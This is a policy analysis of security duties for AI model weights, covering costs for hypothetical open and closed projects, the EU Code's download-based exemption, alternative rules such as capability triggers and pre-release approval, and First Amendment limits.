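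Project A might not have to pay for confidential computing at all. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks for it only "as appropriate", and qualifies outside reviews, break-in tests and bug bounties in similar terms. Without confidential computing, the full list costs Project A 5 percent of its training budget. Project A could also use confidential computing for only the last tenth of the run, when the model is most capable. That would cost about $220,000, and the Code allows developers to phase measures in as a model improves.

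### Costs in openness

Background checks and approval procedures put off people who would otherwise contribute a few evenings' work. No study seems to have measured how many volunteers a project loses this way. The loss is probably small if the checks cover only people who can change the weights, and large if everyone who wants to read the weights needs approval.

A project that guards its weights until the end of training also delays research on its checkpoints. If Project A held back its 26 weekly checkpoints and posted them all on the last day, researchers would wait an average of twelve and a half weeks for each one. This would be a nuisance for someone studying how models learn. If the project decided not to publish at all, outside researchers would never get the checkpoints.

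The delay is more serious for outsiders who might catch a mistake. If somebody finds a fault in the checkpoint from week four, Project A can fix it before spending the remaining 85 percent of its computing budget, about $14 million. If nobody outside can test the model until week 26, the project will already have spent that money. Public logs and loss curves reveal some faults without the weights, so a project can keep part of this benefit while guarding its checkpoints, though a loss curve won't show that a model has learned to give bad answers in Polish.

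### What the same measures also protect

Much of the basic package would be worth buying even if weights had no value to a thief. Project A rents about 1,600 chips for roughly $91,000 a day. An intruder who wrecked two days of training, or used the chips for other jobs for that long, would cost the project more than a year of basic security does. The attackers who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 ran their own job on its research machines.

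Strong logins, updates and monitoring protect passwords, private messages and user data as well as weights. It would be misleading to charge all of their cost to the duty to secure weights. That duty adds mainly the registry of copies, the restrictions on who may read the weights, and most of the confidential computing. In Project A's budget, the slowdown alone makes up nearly three-quarters of the full list's cost, and it mostly buys secrecy for files that will be public within a week. (Confidential computing can also detect tampering with data in memory, so some of the money does protect integrity.)

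### The dispute over burden in the EU drafting

In its comments on the first draft of the EU Code, CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, noted that every open-source model was either unreleased at some point or "developed in public, collaboratively". It argued that requiring substantial security for weights that would become public anyway would put a "substantial burden on open source providers" and bring very little benefit. It asked the drafters to clarify what, if anything, these developers had to do.

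The budget supports CDT Europe's view for a project like A, where the full list costs nearly $3 million and guards each file for a few days. It supports that view less well for a company that trains in private and publishes later. Such a company can guard its weights without giving up any openness during training, and its tests may show that it shouldn't publish. CDT Europe's argument covers such companies too, but it fits only projects like A. The final Code doesn't answer CDT Europe's question about projects that develop in public.

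Hugging Face also complained about the burden on small developers, but on different grounds. In *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments on the first draft, it objected to the list of systemic risks, which it considered speculative and especially damaging to "smaller actors and distributed developers". In *EU AI Act* (2025), on the third draft, it argued that small and open developers couldn't show proper diligence about risks such as loss of control, because there is no scientific consensus on how to measure them. These texts suggest that the systemic-risk duties as a whole may be heavy for small teams, but they don't show that Hugging Face objected to the weight security duty, which neither text discusses.

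Large companies also objected to the security rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry comment in the German parliament's lobby register, called the measures for protecting stored weights too prescriptive. It recommended rules based on risk and outcomes, with the details left to existing technical standards where possible. The final Code moved in that direction by letting each signatory set its own Security Goal and substitute other measures.

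Flexibility of this kind helps developers who have experts to design a substitute and defend it to the regulator, but a ten-person lab may prefer a checklist. Hugging Face similarly said of the Code's copyright rules that smaller developers benefit from clear requirements they can follow without extensive legal help. Free templates, such as METR's public-domain example safety framework, reduce the cost of writing the documents but not the cost of implementing the measures they describe.

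The usual reply to these complaints is that the duties cover very few developers, since the drafters had only about 5 to 15 in mind. Hugging Face disagreed, arguing that small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned of estimates that the EU's threshold would cover "hundreds of such models within a few years", and urged the Commission to update it.

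The reply is stronger for weight security than for the other duties. The exemption for models weaker than a public one frees most small projects from Commitment 6, however many models cross the threshold. An open project that leads the field will usually have a training budget of tens of millions of dollars or more, so the fixed costs won't bankrupt it. Projects for which the full list of security measures would cost 62 percent as much as the training run will almost never have to buy it.

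A small project just over the threshold still has to find out whether it is exempt, which takes testing and perhaps a lawyer. The Code's recitals say that simplified compliance for small companies "should be possible as proportionate", but their example is relief from some reporting, not from security. The recitals also say scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which helps a small project only if its model isn't dangerous.

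### When a few months of protection are worth the price

Extra security is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the cost of the extra security, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of theft without and with it, and L is the harm in dollars from a theft.

Moving from basic measures to the full list costs Project A an extra $2.85 million. If this lowers the chance of a theft during training from 3 percent to 1 percent, it is worth the money only when a theft would do more than about $143 million of harm. A thief would get one week's improvement to a model that is already public and probably weaker than several others. Project A should buy the basic measures and spend any further security money on preventing tampering.

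The result is different for Project B, the large company that tests its model for two months before publishing. It already employs a security team. During the tests it mostly runs the model instead of training it, so confidential computing adds a few percent of overhead if the company tunes the software. Suppose the additional protection costs $1 million and cuts the chance of theft over the two months from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The protection would then be worth its cost if a theft did at least $200 million of harm on average.

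Most of that harm would come from cases where the tests reveal a danger and B cancels publication. If this happens one time in ten, and a theft does little damage otherwise, a theft of the dangerous model would have to do $2 billion of harm to justify the cost. That is a lot for ordinary crime, but a pandemic could do far more harm. If the stolen model had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion, five times the harm needed to justify the cost.

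The decision therefore depends less on the price of security than on whether the tests could plausibly find a problem serious enough to cancel the release. In late 2026, tests of a model at or near the frontier could find one, and two months of strong protection is cheap. If a model is well behind those anyone can already download, a safety test is very unlikely to lead to cancellation, and the $1 million for protection would be better spent on the tests.

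A developer may have little reason to pay for security even when the benefit to the public exceeds the cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft can endanger a closed lab's business, which gives the lab a commercial motive to guard its weights. An open project plans to give its weights away, so it loses almost nothing if they are stolen. Nevo argues that even closed companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise and fall behind competitors if they alone spend heavily on security.

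This is a reason for others to share the cost. If ten university projects used one publicly funded computing centre with a common security team, and its fixed cost stayed at $800,000, each project's share would fall from 49 percent of its training cost to about 5 percent. Nevo proposes that the US government begin with small secure facilities that can run finished models but not train them. Such a facility would suit an open developer like Project B, which needs strong protection only during its two months of testing.

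## Other ways to write the rule

The EU Code ends a developer's duty to guard a set of weights once anyone can download them. Lawmakers could write the rule differently, for example by exempting nonprofits or by requiring permission to publish. Each alternative would fix a fault in the current rule, but most would be harder for regulators to apply.

### The case for the present line

Anyone can check whether weights are public by trying to download them. A regulator can do this without entering the developer's offices or judging its motives or tests. Rivals and journalists can run the same check, so a false claim that weights are public would soon be exposed.

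The line is also hard to game, because a developer that wants to keep its model private can escape the duty only by giving the weights to everyone, and it can't fake that as it could easily lie about its plans. At the prices used for Project A's budget, the training run of Project C, the closed company, would cost about $165 million. C won't give that model to its competitors to save a few million dollars on security.

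The duty also ends at about the point where it stops being useful. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that several analysts call a similar exemption in export rules a "loophole", and finds no clearly viable way to close it. The term is fair if the aim is to keep powerful models from other countries, but it doesn't fit a duty to prevent theft, because nobody needs to steal a public file.

The present line has two main weaknesses. Protection against tampering ends with publication, and a project can end its duties by uploading a dangerous model.

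### Exempting universities and nonprofits

New York already exempts accredited colleges for academic research, and the revenue tests in all three states leave out most nonprofits. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, also set requirements by the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An exemption for every university and nonprofit would go further than any of these measures.

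*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the Trump administration exempted American companies' open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The exemption depends on the developer's nationality and how it releases the model. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials were applying the exemption consistently.

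An exemption for nonprofits would be easy to apply, because legal status is easy to check, and Project A would not have to find out whether it qualifies for the weaker-model exemption. But a developer's legal status is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is. In February 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. This exemption would have released it from any duty to guard weights that it considered too dangerous to publish.

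A company could also abuse the exemption by paying a friendly nonprofit to train a model and then licensing it. Current rules on affiliates wouldn't stop this unless the company controlled the nonprofit. A limit based on the size of the training run would be harder to evade and would still exempt most academic work.

### Registering a publication date

Nobody seems to have proposed a lighter security duty for developers who register a publication date and the tests that could stop it. The closest existing rule is the American export exemption for research that its authors intend to publish. As an option for lawmakers, it might work like this:

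1. Before testing starts, the developer registers a publication date no more than 90 days away and lists the test results that would make it cancel.
2. It guards the weights in full until the tests are over.
3. If the model passes, the developer may drop the most expensive secrecy measures until the publication date, but must keep its protections against tampering.
4. If the model fails, or the date passes without publication, the full duty returns and the developer can't use the lighter one again for that model.

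The second step is necessary because most of the expected harm from a theft of Project B's model disappears only when the model passes its tests. But this step also removes most of the savings. In the earlier example, B's extra protection costs $1 million over two months. If the tests end a week before publication, a lighter duty for that week saves about $115,000, which hardly justifies a new register. A developer that waited months after its tests would save more, but a long unexplained delay is a reason to doubt that the developer will publish at all.

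The register might be more useful for its list of tests. If a developer had to state in advance which results would stop a release, it couldn't quietly change the threshold after seeing the scores. That would partly address the objection that Özcan and colleagues raised about OpenAI's tests. Lawmakers could require this advance statement without changing the security duty.

Developers could still register easy tests. Project C could register a date it didn't expect to meet, though it would gain little because it would have to keep the weights under full protection until it passed the tests. The regulator would need to keep the third step's timing confidential so that thieves didn't learn which week the defences would weaken.

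### Protecting only integrity

A project that posts every checkpoint promptly could have a duty to prevent tampering but none to keep its weights secret. Nobody seems to have proposed this rule either, although CDT Europe's complaint about projects developed in public points towards it.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as well as their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out). The definition applies whether or not the weights have been released or anybody has been hurt, so it avoids two gaps in the state laws. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), leaves out modification, which suggests that they were thinking mainly about theft.

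For a model under a fully open licence, everyone has permission to read and copy the weights, so the developer would have to report only tampering. Under a restrictive licence, somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded copy in breach of the terms has arguably made an unauthorised modification, and a developer can't report every such case. An integrity rule should therefore cover only the developer's working copies and the official files it distributes.

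The duty could consist of measures that open projects can already meet:

- a digital signature on every release
- approval by a second person for any change to the code, data or weights
- a public record of those changes
- fingerprints of the training data, so that others can detect substitutions

The duty should last as long as the developer distributes the model, because people may keep downloading it for years. Project A's $110,000 package of basic measures already includes signed releases, and most of the other work is record-keeping that a project developed in public does anyway.

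To qualify as open, a project might have to post each checkpoint within seven days of saving it. Anyone could compare the upload dates with the public training log, but they couldn't see a private variant, such as a checkpoint that the staff had trained further on hacking tasks. The rule should apply the full security duty to any weights that miss the deadline, as it does to ordinary unreleased weights. Claiming to be open would then not exempt a project that held back its best model from protecting that model.

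Thieves could still get each checkpoint a few days before its release, but the larger risk is that a project developing its model in public eventually posts a checkpoint that nobody should possess.

### A trigger based on dangerous capabilities

Another rule would let a project publish checkpoints until tests showed the model was becoming dangerous, and then require it to stop. The closest proposal is the system of release tiers from Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

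Most models could remain fully open under their proposal. If a frontier model exceeded defined safety thresholds but was scientifically valuable, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as medical archives such as the UK Biobank share sensitive data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and testing methods. The authors accept that some future models may not fit any open tier.

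Letting approved researchers download the weights is the weakest part of this plan, since LLaMA leaked after being shared this way. A sandbox is much safer for a dangerous model because the weights stay with the developer.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar for the United States. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, and the safeguards each level requires. Officials would publish the levels within six months. This would help with one of the main difficulties of a capability trigger, that developers currently decide for themselves what counts as dangerous.

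The tiers proposed by Özcan and colleagues apply when a developer releases a model. Applying them to checkpoints during training creates a new problem, because the earlier checkpoints are already public. Suppose an open project's training run is ten times the size of Project A's and costs about $167 million over 26 weeks. The week 20 checkpoint fails a safety test, so the project stops publishing. But the week 19 checkpoint, the code and the data are already public. Someone with about $6.4 million for a week of computing could train the week 19 checkpoint to the level of the one that failed.

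A safety margin would raise that price. If the project stopped publishing after week 16, an outsider would need four more weeks of training, which would cost about $26 million. That would deter most criminals but not a government. A larger margin would also deny researchers more checkpoints that are harmless. Post-training can add some dangerous abilities for far less than these amounts.

The project would also need its secrecy measures ready before the trigger, because it can't hire a security team, check its staff and build a register of copies on the day a test fails. An open project near the threshold would therefore have to pay much of what a closed company pays, even if its model never crossed the threshold. Project D, the decentralised network, couldn't comply by keeping later checkpoints secret, because its contributors' machines need the weights. It would have to stop training or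 move to machines it controls.

The trigger would matter soon if officials set it near today's frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The rule would therefore need its own version of the weaker-model exemption, in case a developer not bound by it published a model above the threshold.

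Developers could avoid the trigger by testing rarely, or by making little effort to find out what the model can do. A company that wanted to close its models for commercial reasons could use a borderline result as an excuse. Independent testers would make both harder.

### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, nobody could publish weights without permission. The clearest current example is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act from December 2026, which would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A 2025 bill, which specifically included open-source release, would have prohibited deployment of the largest models unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal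 oversight into frontier AI*.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. For an open-weight model, officials would have to use that authority before the developer published the weights.

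Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. As of December 2026, none of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

The July version of FRONTIER dealt most directly with weight security. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to cover weight security in their published frameworks. A new Commerce Department official would also have written minimum requirements for the frameworks, which could have included a minimum level of security. The three state laws have no such minimum, and a federal one is less likely because the revised bill has no binding standards. Neither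 the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor Jacobs's announcement mentions a rule on weight security or an exemption for open weights in MONITOR or SAFE.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, included frameworks that would have covered the cybersecurity of "nonpublic model weights", according to ArcaMax. If the bill itself uses that term, it would settle some of the hard cases under California's law. The weights behind a commercial chatbot are clearly nonpublic, even though customers use the model every day. Leaked weights are public even if the developer never released them. The draft would also have had the Government Accountability Office audit the measures that protect weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which could supply some of the missing evidence about what security costs and how well it works.

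Approval is the only one of the five alternatives that puts an outside check on every publication, but it gives thieves more time to steal the weights before they are published. Project A would need 26 approvals for its weekly checkpoints. If each took 30 days, the project would have about four unpublished checkpoints waiting at any time. It would have to guard each one for a month, whereas it now publishes each within a week at most.

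The regulator can also become a target for theft. The 2025 bill would have required developers to hand over weights on request, which would have created another copy to steal. SAFE's plan to put evaluators inside companies could avoid this.

Many companies oppose a general ban on open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies want regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights make advanced AI more widely available and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

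Conditions on release can still amount to a ban, depending on the test for approval. No current open-weight model would pass if its developer had to show that nobody could remove its safeguards, but many would pass if the developer instead had to show that the model would be safe without them. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to prohibit everything that makes these models good. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more charitable, and says that the few people whose proposals would rule out open weights regard this as collateral damage.

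SAFE also has a timing problem, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, they will have matched today's best closed models about a year before then.

### The alternatives applied to the four projects

The table assumes that each rule covers all four projects, whatever their size, and ignores the weaker-model exemption.

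| Rule | A: open nonprofit | B: publishes after two months | C: closed company | D: decentralised network | Risk left | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by type of developer | Exempt | Full duty until upload | Full duty | Exempt only if a university or nonprofit runs it | Theft of a dangerous model from an exempt developer | Company trains through a friendly nonprofit |
| Registered publication date | Little use, since each wait is under a week | Full duty until tests are passed, then a lighter one | Full duty | Little use, since contributors already have the weights | Theft of a model whose dangers the tests missed | Easy tests |
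| Integrity only, if checkpoints are public | Signed releases and control over changes | Full duty until upload | Full duty | Signed releases and checks on contributions | Publication of a dangerous checkpoint | Private variants that outsiders can't see |
| Capability trigger | Tests in training, then secrecy if one fails | Tests, and no open release above the threshold | Tests, with weights already secret | Tests, and a halt or a move to trusted machines if one fails | Outsiders continue from the last public checkpoint | Weak tests, or a borderline result as an excuse to stay closed |
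| Approval before release | 26 applications | One application, with full security until the answer | Nothing unless it publishes | Approval before strangers can join | Theft during the wait, and models from abroad | Officials delay or favour some developers |

The integrity rule offers the most benefit for the burden it imposes, and lawmakers could add it and keep the download test for secrecy. Only the capability trigger and the approval rule could stop a dangerous publication, but both require skilled testers and would be very hard on decentralised projects. They also deal with whether a developer should publish at all, which is a bigger decision than how well it should guard the weights beforehand.

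### Free speech

The US Constitution may limit these choices. If weights are a form of expression, a law that forbids a developer to publish them could be a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such laws.

Vagle argued in October 2026 that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Within a short fixed period, the censor had to either approve the film or go to court and prove that it was unprotected. A similar AI licensing law would give the regulator a firm deadline and make it defend every refusal before a judge. This would also limit the delays that make approval awkward for Project A.

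The best-known precedent for treating code as speech is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program's source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision.

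Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so courts may still strike down a licensing law even if they doubt that the weights themselves are protected.

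By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of "pure speech", so courts should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to laws that regulate them. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a middle position. It questions whether a chatbot's answers are human-to-human communication, because the chatbot's makers may disagree with what it writes, but accepts that some laws about AI systems or their weights could be unconstitutional.

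Courts have done little to settle whether model weights are protected speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech was "not prepared" to hold that it was, and that the parties then settled. That case concerned a chatbot's answers, so a ruling might not have applied to weights. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called for cases to test whether creating and distributing frontier AI is protected expression.

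Rozenshtein's argument seems strong for a commercial model that people download only to run, but it is weaker for the checkpoints of an open research project. Scientists study such checkpoints, so posting them is a lot like publishing experimental data. Rozenshtein denies only a general right to distribute weights, which is compatible with a narrower claim for research checkpoints.

The present security duties mostly avoid the problem because they require developers to prevent theft but don't forbid publication. California's clause covers only "unauthorized" transfers, and a developer under the EU Code can end its duty at any time by publishing the weights. These duties are like requiring a newspaper to lock its office, rather than requiring it to get permission to print. An exemption for nonprofits or an integrity-only duty would also leave developers free to publish. So would a registered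 publication date, if the developer could still publish after a failed test. A capability trigger or an approval rule would restrict publication itself.

Even a pure security duty can restrict some sharing before publication. If a developer may give unreleased weights only to people who have passed a background check, it can't show its work to any colleague it chooses. The restriction would be much worse for Project D, because its network trains the model by sending weights to strangers. A court might accept the rule as an ordinary safety measure for a company's data centre but find that it goes too far for Project D.

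The First Amendment wouldn't help Project A with its European duties, the ones most likely to affect it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and scientific research but allows proportionate limits on both. A European court would probably focus less on whether weights are speech than on whether a secrecy rule achieves enough to justify its burden. That would be difficult to show for checkpoints that will be public within a week.
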